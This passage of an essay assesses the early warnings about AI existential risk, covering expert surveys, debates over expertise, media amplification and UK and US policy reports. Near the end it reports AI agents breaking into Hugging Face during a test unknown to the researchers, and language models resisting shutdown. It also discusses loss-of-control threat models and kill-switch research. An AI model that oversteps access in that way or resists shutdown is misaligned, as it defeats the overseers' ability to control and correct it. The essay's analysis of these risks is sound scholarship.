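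Ng built systems like those of 2015 and described them accurately, but his description was a poor guide to how long their limits would last. He told Splinter that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, yet he also wrote that nobody could predict the next breakthrough. Language models have since learned mainly from unlabelled text, an approach he had called exciting. They are still trained on far more text than any person reads, but they now translate well. The comparison with Mars also depends on people being able to wait for the problem to appear and then fix it. It is reasonable to wait with an overcrowded colony, but not with a machine that might resist being fixed.

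Brooks made his best-known remark in a July 2017 TechCrunch interview, which *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017) reprints in part. He named Hawking and Rees among those who called AI an existential threat and said that they all "don't work in AI themselves." People who do, he said, know how hard it is to get anything to work as a product. He thought outsiders mistakenly judge a program's abilities the way they would judge a person's. If a person does something very well, we can usually guess what else that person can do. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, people made the same guess about the program and concluded that it could do almost anything.

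That September, Brooks (2017) published a longer essay. To show how far away self-improving machines were, he wrote that no program could understand one page of computer code as well as a student after a month of a first programming course. He made a similar point about brain simulation, noting that biologists had known the full wiring of a worm with 302 neurons for about thirty years, but a project to simulate the worm was not yet halfway to its goal. He also thought Bostrom's paper clip machine was impossible, because a machine clever enough to outwit human society would understand that it was causing people trouble.

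Brooks's warning against judging machines as we judge people is still useful, since a language model can solve a difficult mathematical problem and then fail at something a child can do. His example about code is out of date, because language models now write and correct long programs. His objection to the paper clip machine was weak even in 2017 because, in Tegmark's terms, a machine may learn what people want without adopting it as a goal, so it could understand the trouble it causes and still not stop.

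He had a stronger complaint about how people argued with him. Whenever he doubted that a future machine could do something, they told him he did not appreciate how powerful it would be. No evidence can refute a claim about a machine with unlimited powers, so he called such arguments faith-based. Howard, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, similarly objected that people who gave these warnings rarely spelled out their argument. That criticism is fair of the 2014 op-ed but not of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which gives its reasons over several chapters.

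### Lists and surveys

Defenders of the warnings answered Naam with a list of their own. Besides Russell, it included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, who had said that future AIs would not be under human control. David McAllester, a machine-learning researcher in Chicago, considered self-improving machines inevitable and "incredibly dangerous". The list refuted the claim that no real expert was worried, but it did not show how common the worry was. Not everyone on it was alarmed, either. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, welcomed intelligent machines as humanity's heirs.

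Experts who supported research on the danger did not necessarily expect a disaster. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015. Two months later, in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, Sherman quoted him as saying of a loss of control, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." Horvitz expected researchers to prevent it by acting early.

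In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a poll of 170 people from four groups, conducted in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent saw an even chance of it arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. One group consisted of the 100 most cited AI researchers, of whom only 29 replied. Those 29 put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8 per cent on average, according to *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, a World Economic Forum article by Luke Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and shared Bostrom's concern, but he advised readers not to rely heavily on these answers, because people who build search engines and drones are not experts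 in long-term forecasting.

In 2016 Etzioni tried to show that Bostrom had misjudged the field. The AAAI asked 193 of its fellows on Etzioni's behalf when they thought people would achieve superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that, of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent thought it would take more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said never. Etzioni concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

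Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Etzioni had not asked whether superintelligence was a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, and Etzioni had counted him among the unworried. The same results would have supported a headline that three quarters of the fellows thought superintelligence inevitable. Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that by Etzioni's reasoning nobody should worry about climate change either, since its worst effects are decades away. In November 2016 Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he did not withdraw his conclusion. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was a reasonable thing to think about over 50 or 100 years. His dispute with Russell was therefore mostly about when to start work, which could not be settled by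 asking 80 fellows when they expected superintelligence.

The largest surveys come from Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts. Since 2016, they have questioned researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In the 2023 round, they asked how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

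The latest round of the survey was run in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, puts the median estimate of the risk at 10 per cent and the mean at 18.3 per cent. When Grace's team combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance. The median respondent saw an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, drew attention to the spread. A quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1 per cent or less and another quarter at 25 per cent or more, so a reader who wants to defer to the experts has to choose which ones.

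These figures are also uncertain because few people responded. The team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent. The 51 per cent who gave at least a 10 per cent chance amount to about 760 people, or fewer than 4 per cent of those invited. People who already find the subject alarming may be more likely to respond. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives an extreme example of this kind of self-selection, in which the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer of about 50 per cent beforehand.

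The wording of the questions also matters a great deal. Respondents asked when machines would be able to do every occupation gave a median date of 2098, 56 years later than those asked about every task. In an earlier round, reported by Grace (2022), the median chance of extinction or similar ruin was 10 per cent from a failure to control AI, but 5 per cent from AI in general. These answers would be inconsistent if one person gave both, because losing control is only one of the ways AI might ruin humanity, but different people answered the two questions.

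Thomas Dietterich, the former AAAI president who had signed the 2015 letter, declined an invitation to take the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. A University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and reached the opposite conclusion to the 2023 survey. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not". In November 2026, however, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* described a survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

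Popular Science was wrong to treat genuine AI researchers as a group who were not worried, because hundreds of published researchers say in the surveys that they are. The surveys can't establish that the risk is 10 per cent.

### What an expert is

Critics accused Hawking of what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls "epistemic trespassing", in which an expert in one field passes judgement in another without the evidence or skills it requires. Ballantyne also discusses hybrid questions, which need knowledge from several fields. Whether AI might end civilisation is a hybrid question, because it depends on how machines learn, how companies compete, what governments can enforce and how much risk is acceptable. AI researchers can therefore trespass too, for example by confidently claiming that no company would build a dangerous machine.

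The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans approach expertise differently. Collins (2018), in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?*, defines an expert as someone who has become part of a community of specialists and absorbed its members' unwritten knowledge. People with contributory expertise can do the community's work, while those with interactional expertise can't, but have talked with people who can for so long that they make the same practical judgements.

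Collins tested this on himself. Since 1972 he had studied physicists who search for gravitational waves, without doing any physics himself. He and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered a set of technical questions, and other physicists in the field tried to guess whose answers were whose. Collins did better than the physicist. An outsider can therefore acquire real understanding of a field, but Collins did so after decades of immersion. Russell had contributory expertise in AI in 2014. Rees regularly met specialists through his Cambridge centre and may have picked up some interactional expertise, though nobody tested him. Hawking's public remarks give little sign of such expertise.

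In a lecture at Oxford in November 2018, Brooks included among those alarmed about AI an unnamed MIT physics professor, evidently Tegmark, who had never given a talk on AI or computer science there. Brooks (2018) meant this as a joke about credentials, but Tegmark had by then moved much of his research to machine learning. He later helped write a program that rediscovers physics formulas from tables of data. This work made him an AI researcher by any ordinary standard, but it did not make his arguments in *Life 3.0* any better or worse.

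The critics also overlooked that, under Collins's definition, experts can be wrong and still be experts, as alchemists were. Nobody could join a community of people with experience of superintelligent machines, because no such machines existed. Ng and LeCun knew more than almost anyone about the neural networks of 2015. To conclude that outsiders should be quiet about 2060, the critics needed to show that this knowledge also made them good at predicting distant developments, and the field's record of predictions offered little support for that.

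### Five claims in one warning

The warning consists of five claims, and they call for different kinds of knowledge.

The least disputed claim is that human-level AI is possible. Physicists can judge whether any law of nature forbids it, neuroscientists know what brains do, and computer scientists know what machines can compute. Hawking and Wilczek could contribute to this question as physicists, and Brooks agreed with them that human-level AI is possible. He wrote that he would never have gone into AI if he had thought it impossible in principle. In his essay, he also quotes Arthur C. Clarke's rule that when "a distinguished but elderly scientist" calls something possible, he is almost certainly right.

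Whether human-level AI will arrive within decades is a question for AI researchers, who know the obstacles, and for people who study forecasting, who know how often such predictions fail. Physics doesn't help answer it. Elektor's *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) quotes the physicist Louis Del Monte, who expected machines to match the human mind between 2025 and 2030, and the AI researcher Pei Wang, who said that progress was much slower than outsiders believed. Progress since then has been faster than Wang's remark suggests, but Del Monte's confident dates did not come from his knowledge of physics. Hawking gave a wiser answer when he told Reddit users that nobody knew when human-level AI would arrive.

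The claim that AI could rapidly improve itself belongs partly to computer science and partly to economics. Computer scientists can measure how well programs do AI research, and economists can study whether discoveries become harder to make as a field matures, which determines the difficulty term in Bostrom's formula. Hawking told the BBC that such self-improvement "would" happen, but the median researcher in Grace's later 2022 survey thought there was only about an even chance that an argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct.

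AI researchers have their strongest claim to authority on whether a machine's goals might escape control, because they can run experiments on real systems. Decision theorists and philosophers can also contribute, since part of the argument concerns what any capable machine would have reason to do. Brooks answered the warning about control by pointing out that people lived for thousands of years with horses, which were stronger than they were and had desires of their own, even though "we had not a single theorem about horses". The comparison is a good reason not to insist on mathematical proof of safety, but it is much less reassuring about a superintelligence, because horses never became better at planning than their riders.

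The last claim is that even a modest probability of catastrophe justifies research. AI researchers have no special authority on how much risk is worth paying to reduce. This is a question about values and costs, and anyone can check the reasoning. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster that kills all eight billion people is one in a thousand, and that Musk's $10 million of research would remove a thousandth of that risk. The expected number of lives saved is

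8,000,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 8,000

or one life for every $1,250, which would make it an excellent charity. If the chance of disaster is one in a billion instead, the same money saves 0.008 of a life, and each life costs more than a billion dollars. The answer depends on the probability and on how much the research achieves, and both numbers here are invented. AI specialists are needed again to make better guesses at them.

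### Price on the burden of proof

Huw Price, who had founded the Cambridge centre with Rees and Tallinn, developed this last claim into a general rule. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He was responding to a 2023 Nature editorial that called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday. Because wrongly dismissing a real danger could be catastrophic, he thinks that people who want to set the danger aside, even AI experts, need a far stronger case than those who want to study it.

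Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after engineers warned that cold weather might damage its rubber seals. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a better standard. It has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights, which he treats as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk if the whole species were at stake.

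The argument works well against Nature's editors, who had no evidence that the risk was negligible. It also exposes a flaw in the reply that Hawking was not an expert. His lack of expertise is a reason to give his opinion little weight, but it does not justify the confidence needed to ignore the danger.

Price's rule is harder to apply than he suggests. Nobody can show that a new technology has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe, so a strict version of the rule might forbid almost anything. Price recognises this objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities always count, you should hand your wallet to an unarmed mugger who threatens an enormous disaster. Price answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are "very far from tiny", but they come from surveys and the personal judgement of people whose expertise is in dispute. He also advises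 listening to experts "insofar as you can tell who they are", but the original difficulty was identifying the experts.

Price's low bar also applies only to taking a risk seriously. It is a much better argument for the research that the 2015 open letter called for than for the ban that the Future of Life Institute demanded ten years later.

### How much an endorsement is worth

A reader who can't judge the technical arguments may still learn something from who believes them. How much depends on whether the believers reached their views separately, as a simple calculation shows. The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the warning is true, which is odds of 1 to 19. An eminent scientist then endorses it, and the reader judges that this endorsement is twice as likely if the warning is true as if it is false. The rule for updating is

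new odds = old odds × 2

so the odds become 2 to 19, and the probability rises to 2/21, or about 9.5 per cent. If four scientists endorse the warning independently, the reader doubles the odds four times. They become 16 to 19, and the probability is 16/35, or about 46 per cent. But if three of the four are just repeating what the fourth told them, the reader has learned only one thing, and the probability is 9.5 per cent again.

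The op-ed is much closer to one endorsement than to four, because the signatories acted together and relied on the same argument of Good's. Russell's name probably adds something, since he knew the field. It also matters who was never asked. If one in fifty of a thousand eminent scientists would sign an alarming statement about AI whether or not it was true, an organiser could find twenty signatories. Finding four would then be no evidence for the statement, and a reader who started at 5 per cent would have no reason to change that estimate.

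The critics' testimony should be discounted in the same way. Naam's post quotes four experts, but he took LeCun's words from the Popular Science interviews. Ng's words had appeared in Splinter in February, and Michael Littman's in Sherman's article in March. A reader who saw all four articles might have thought that many researchers had dismissed the danger, when the articles repeatedly quoted the same few.

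Newspapers also seldom reported that physicists disagreed with one another. In the 2015 Edge collection to which Rees and Wilczek contributed, Freeman Dyson wrote that he did not expect thinking machines in the foreseeable future, and added that he was often wrong. Lawrence Krauss wrote in the same collection that he did not share most of the concerns and was excited by the prospect. Roger Penrose, Hawking's old collaborator, had long argued that no digital computer could understand anything as people do. Someone who starts at 5 per cent and doubles the odds because Hawking was worried should, by the same reasoning, halve them because Dyson was not, and so return to 5 per cent.

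### Warnings from inside the field

The complaint about credentials became much harder to make in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that May so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Bengio, one of the experts Popular Science had cited against Hawking and Gates, also began to warn that people might lose control of it. Hinton and Bengio had shared the Turing Award in computing with LeCun for their work on neural networks.

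In October 2024 Hinton also won a Nobel Prize, in physics. He shared it with John Hopfield, a physicist who in 1982 used ideas from the study of magnetic materials to design a network that stores memories. Hopfield too said that he was unnerved by technology that people neither control nor fully understand. The prize shows that physics helped to create modern AI, but it does little for Hawking's standing, because Hopfield's work did not draw on the physics of black holes. Winning a prize for inventing a method also doesn't make someone a reliable forecaster of what others will do with it. Hinton acknowledged the difficulty in September 2026, when he told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence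 Could Kill Humans* (2026).

By then the warnings were coming from people who built the newest systems. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, says that those who predicted disaster had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. In July, however, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote in a post that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. The post had 24 million views within two days, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* reports that Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the standard method of training language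 models on human feedback, then said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, summarises them. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that figure absurdly high. Nanda does not see danger everywhere, since he had earlier found that language models probably resisted a shutdown out of confusion.

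Such people know things that Hawking could not have known, such as how the newest models behave before their release. But they are not a fair sample, because Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and safety researchers were overrepresented. Some critics also suspect that warnings about dangerous AI are a way to advertise how powerful it is. Mary Phuong of DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Coxon's warning is harder to explain that way, since he gave up his job to make it.

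Some AI researchers remain unconvinced. LeCun still rejects the predictions of extinction and thinks that language models are not the route to human-level intelligence. In May 2025, Brooks was still comparing the excitement about language models with the hype about humanoid robots, according to *Roboticist Rodney Brooks on generative AI hype*. Etzioni also had doubts, but he listed events that would change his mind. According to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, these are programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and success at limited versions of Turing's test for machine intelligence. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, and language models have passed many limited versions of Turing's test.

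Even if Hinton and Coxon are right about the risk, that does not show that Hawking's reasoning was sound, because someone can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning. Hawking relied on Moore's law and the slowness of biological evolution, whereas recent warnings from inside the laboratories are based largely on the behaviour of systems that nobody had built when he was alive.

The later warnings are partly a result of the early ones, so they can't serve as a separate test of them. Many people who work on AI safety entered the field because they had read Bostrom or others who made the same argument, and some had grants from the programme that Musk's gift paid for. The catastrophe has also not happened, so agreement among insiders, however wide, doesn't show that the early warnings were correct.

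The early arguments have to be judged on what the people making them could have known. Hawking's 2014 statement to the BBC that AI would take off on its own was poorly supported at the time, and Hinton's later change of mind does not alter that. Hawking's answer on Reddit the following year, that AI could be dangerous because it was competent, even without malice, was good reasoning regardless of Hinton's later departure from Google.

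## Effects on the press, the public and policy

Tegmark credited the 2014 op-ed with setting off a wave of media coverage, while Andrew Ng worried that talk of evil AI was making leaders neglect job losses. Both men assumed that the warnings had a large effect. Researchers have since looked for that effect in newspaper archives, tweets, survey experiments and government reports. They have shown that fears about AI grew, but have had much more trouble showing who caused the increase.

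### Newspapers

The longest record comes from the New York Times. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, extracted over 8,000 paragraphs about AI from the more than three million articles the newspaper published between January 1986 and May 2016. They paid three people to read each paragraph, rate how optimistic it was and mark any hopes or fears it expressed, including the fear that humans would lose control of powerful AI systems.

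The share of articles that mentioned AI began to climb steeply in late 2009. Among those articles, fear of losing control of AI became more than three times as common as it had been in the 1980s. But optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

The rise began more than four years before the op-ed, so Hawking and his co-authors can't have started it. Fast and Horvitz say the cause is unclear, but note that the rise followed new successes with neural networks and a front-page story about the AAAI panel on AI's long-term future, which Horvitz had co-chaired. In 2009 the newspaper was already describing computer scientists who debated whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Hawking appeared in the coverage later, as in a 2015 article that explained what led "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking to worry".

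Fast and Horvitz based this trend on only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. They counted a mention if just one of the three readers had marked it. When they checked this rule for fear of military uses of AI, about one in five of the paragraphs counted did not express that fear. A similar error rate here would leave about 187 genuine mentions. The trend may well be real, since a program trained on the articles found a similar rise in Reddit posts between 2010 and 2015. But so few mentions a year cannot show whether the fear jumped after any particular remark of Hawking's.

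Nerlich found a later rise. Her search of English-language news since 2005 returned over 2,000 articles, with a clear increase only from about 2017, which she attributed to advances in machine learning and growing ethical concerns. Her search terms probably explain part of the difference. She searched for the phrase "existential risk", so she would have missed an article in which Hawking warned of "the end of the human race" unless the journalist also used the academic term. Her count measures the spread of Bostrom's vocabulary, which is not quite the same as how often newspapers discussed the danger. In the British articles, Musk's name appeared more often from 2015, alongside those of Rees and Bostrom.

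### Twitter and the amplification of risk

In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Paul Slovic and others proposed the social amplification of risk framework to explain why some small dangers frighten people more than larger ones do. In their account, the process starts with a sign of danger, usually an accident. Scientists, journalists, officials and ordinary people pass this signal on, and each may strengthen it, weaken it or change its meaning. The public's reaction can then lead to new laws, higher insurance costs or a loss of trust, with effects far beyond the original harm. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 caused no confirmed deaths, but it led to stricter regulation and helped turn many Americans against nuclear power.

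Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, applied this framework to tweets about AI from 2007 to 2018. They found that the risk people associated with AI was mostly existential, and that this association became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. No AI disaster explained the change, so they attributed it to experts who had taken public positions. Hawking's BBC interview fits the pattern well, since headline writers made his remark more alarming. Neri and Cozman count new companies, new institutes and a White House policy initiative among the secondary effects.

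Computers had caused some real accidents by then. In May 2010 automated trading contributed to a "flash crash", in which American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. In August 2012 faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital about $440 million in under an hour. If Neri and Cozman are right, neither accident shaped the public's idea of AI risk as much as a danger that had never occurred. This may be partly because few people thought of trading software as AI.

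The timing supports their explanation only loosely. Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in October 2014 and Hawking spoke to the BBC in December, so a change after that quarter could be due to either man or to both. The op-ed had appeared two quarters earlier, which is a reason to doubt that it changed the discussion on Twitter by itself, whatever its effect on newspapers. Neri and Cozman acknowledge that reconstructing how the idea spread would require a network analysis that follows it from one account to the next.

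The word "amplification" may also suggest that people became too afraid, but a study of tweets can't show that. Without a record of AI catastrophes to compare the fear with, researchers can't tell whether it was exaggerated or overdue.

In *Tweeting AI*, Manikonda and Kambhampati (2018) complained that "a few people with outsized megaphones" dominated media coverage of AI, and set out to measure what everyone else thought about it. They collected about 200,000 distinct tweets from 33,000 ordinary users who had used hashtags such as #ai and #bigdata, and compared them with tweets from 9,851 people whose profiles suggested they were AI experts. A program scored the positive and negative words, and both groups were more positive than negative.

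Manikonda and Kambhampati also concluded that experts were more negative about AI than the lay public, but their own figures point the other way. The experts did score higher for negative words, at 0.60 against 0.248. They also scored much higher for positive words, at 3.25 against 0.82. The ratio of positive to negative was therefore

3.25 / 0.60 ≈ 5.4 for experts

0.82 / 0.248 ≈ 3.3 for ordinary users

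The experts used more emotional words of both kinds, and the balance of those words was more favourable to AI.

Whether experts' tweets spread more readily than ordinary users' depended on who counted as an expert. An earlier version of the paper, *Tweeting AI* (Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati, 2017), used a list of 30 "AI influencers" from IBM, which included the AI researcher Oren Etzioni but also the writer Martin Ford and Elon Musk. It concluded that ordinary users' tweets spread more readily. The later version, with 9,851 experts, concluded the opposite.

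Neither version can measure the effect of Hawking's warnings. The ordinary users' tweets all date from February 2017, so there is no earlier sample to compare them with. The users also weren't typical of the public, since the most common occupations in their profiles were manager, entrepreneur and consultant. The positive tone of their tweets is compatible with Neri and Cozman's finding, because people can think mainly of extinction when the subject is risk and still tweet mostly about new products.

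### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Critics of the warnings often argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Nature's 2023 editorial against doomsday talk, which Huw Price answered, made this argument. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024.

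Some participants were assigned to read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

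The headlines about extinction made people somewhat more worried about it, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, readers also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which is consistent with distraction, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests and did not recur in the third study. Even people who had just read about extinction thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe.

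The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If every one of them were false, tests at the usual 5 per cent level would still produce

69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5

apparent discoveries by luck.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, that readers who start to fear extinction stop caring about bias. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of repeated headlines, since each person read five headlines once and answered straight away. Coverage of extinction can also draw attention away from bias without changing readers' minds. If an editor has room for one story about AI and picks Hawking's, the story about a biased hiring program does not appear.

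Hoes and Gilardi varied what the warnings said but not who gave them, so their results can't show whether Hawking's name made a warning more or less convincing. To test that, researchers would have to give three groups the same warning and change only the name attached to it, using Hawking's for one group, an AI researcher's for another and none for the third. The difference might well be small. If people's answers on a five-point scale typically vary by about one point, reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 takes roughly 1,600 people per group, or about 4,800 in total, as many as took part in Hoes and Gilardi's third study. The experiment would also measure the effect of Hawking's name now, years after his death, and readers in 2014 may have reacted differently.

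### Government reports

In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) argued that the warnings reached governments. Galanos used the term "expanding experts" for people who extend their authority from one field to another, and traced their statements from the press into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States between 2014 and 2018. Galanos also found that AI specialists were largely absent from the debate. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos named Hawking and Musk as people who had influenced discussion of AI policy with little or no knowledge of how to program AI.

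One of the clearest traces of the op-ed is in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's report *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). In the introduction, the committee notes that people disagree about when human-level AI might arrive and whether it is possible. It then quotes the op-ed's line that dismissing intelligent machines would be "potentially our worst mistake ever", attributing it to "Professor Stephen Hawking and others". The committee used the Huffington Post's wording, not The Independent's.

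The quotation played little part in the report, where the committee used it to illustrate one side of a disagreement. The report's eight conclusions and recommendations deal with education, digital skills, investment in robotics, and problems such as bias, privacy and accountability, and none concerns superintelligence. The committee thought it too soon for regulations covering the whole field. Tania Mathias, the committee's interim chair, said in the press notice reproduced in WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016) that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots in *Star Wars*.

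The institutes that the scientists had helped to found had more influence than the quotation. Rees's Cambridge centre, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute and two Oxford groups jointly proposed a commission on AI like Mary Warnock's 1980s inquiry into the ethics of in vitro fertilisation. The committee cited their proposal and recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. Its duties would include advising the government on any regulation needed to limit AI's progress. The innovation charity Nesta and the organisation Future Advocacy had also argued for a similar body, so the four groups were not solely responsible for the recommendation.

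The committee also heard from AI specialists. Its twelve witnesses included Stephen Muggleton, who represented the AAAI, and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, but not Hawking, Rees or Tegmark. Three of its members visited DeepMind and questioned two of the founders. The report also describes computer science work by DeepMind and Oxford researchers on a small, technical version of the control problem. They were working on a "kill switch" that would let people interrupt a system repeatedly without the system learning to prevent it.

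The committee said it started the inquiry because the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy when asked. According to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* (2016), the inquiry opened on 22 March 2016. DeepMind's AlphaGo had finished beating the Go champion Lee Sedol a week earlier, so the members had reasons besides Hawking's warnings to be thinking about AI.

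Two other government documents discuss superintelligence but set it aside. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the White House published on the same day as the Commons report, described the idea of an intelligence explosion but concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little influence on current policy. It said the best preparation was to work on existing problems of safety, security and privacy, and to fund long-term research. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee reached a similar view in *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* The committee judged many hopes and fears about AI unrealistic and expected the real risks to be more mundane, though still pressing. But it proposed, as one of five principles for an AI code, that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

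These documents are evidence that the warnings entered policy discussions, but not that they determined policy. Galanos's later doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), supports the same conclusion. Galanos again blamed influential non-specialists for shaping public perception and government policy, but also observed that governments had come to treat AI as a narrow technical field with little connection to the old aim of replicating intelligence. Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, who feared that hype would lead people to expect or dread more than researchers could deliver, though many admitted to slightly exaggerating their own promises to win funding.

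Other scholars credit specialists with more influence. Schopmans (2026) argues in *Experts, knowledge, and the contested making of global AI governance* that AI experts were pivotal in making AI something for governments to regulate. Schopmans counts both computer scientists and members of civil society groups as experts, a definition that would probably include the staff of Rees's centre and Tegmark's institute. Someone who reserves the word for people who build AI systems would see the same events as outsiders shaping policy.

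### The problem of cause

The scientists' fame might have helped or hurt their case. Each possibility leads to different predictions, only some of which can be checked against the existing evidence.

| | If their fame helped | If their fame hurt | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | More people discuss the danger seriously | More people discuss it, but mostly to mock it | Discussion grew, but a count of articles or tweets does not separate respect from ridicule |
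| Present harms | Concern about them holds steady or grows | Concern about them falls | Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent fall |
| Belief | A warning convinces more readers with Hawking's name on it | It convinces fewer | None of the studies above compared messengers |
| Policy | Governments act on the danger | Governments neglect AI specialists, or dismiss the danger as science fiction | The Commons committee heard specialists and backed a commission, but gave superintelligence little attention |

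Even where the evidence fits a prediction, the scientists may not have caused the effect. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind for a reported £400 million. *Transcendence* and the op-ed came out in the spring, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the summer. In August Musk recommended the book to his Twitter followers and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, so at least some of his alarm seems to have come from Bostrom, a philosopher. By the time Hawking spoke to the BBC in December, the public could have come across the idea of existential risk from AI in several other places.

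Progress in AI could also have caused both the warnings and the coverage. Better image recognition and large investments gave scientists a reason to speak up and editors a reason to print stories about AI. In that case, both would have increased even if nobody had paid attention to the scientists. Coverage can prompt warnings too. Once AI was in the news, journalists had a reason to ask famous people about it, and Hawking's most quoted sentence was an answer to a reporter's question.

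One partial remedy is to compare stories about the danger with stories about AI in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that articles about losing control of AI rose from 10 a month to 40 after the warnings, while all articles about AI rose from 100 to 300. General interest tripled, so it would account for about 30 of the 40:

40 − 10 × (300 / 100) = 10

That would leave ten articles a month unexplained, and Hawking, Musk and Bostrom would still share the credit for those. The method also works only if the warnings did not increase coverage of AI as a whole.

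Hawking's BBC interview offers a better chance of isolating one man's effect, because he gave it at the launch of his new communication system, and the launch date had no obvious connection with Musk's remarks, Bostrom's book or any advance in AI. If hourly counts of tweets about AI and extinction on 2 December 2014 jumped suddenly after the BBC published its report, Hawking almost certainly caused the jump. The counts would measure how widely his warning spread that day, but not whether anyone still believed it a year later.
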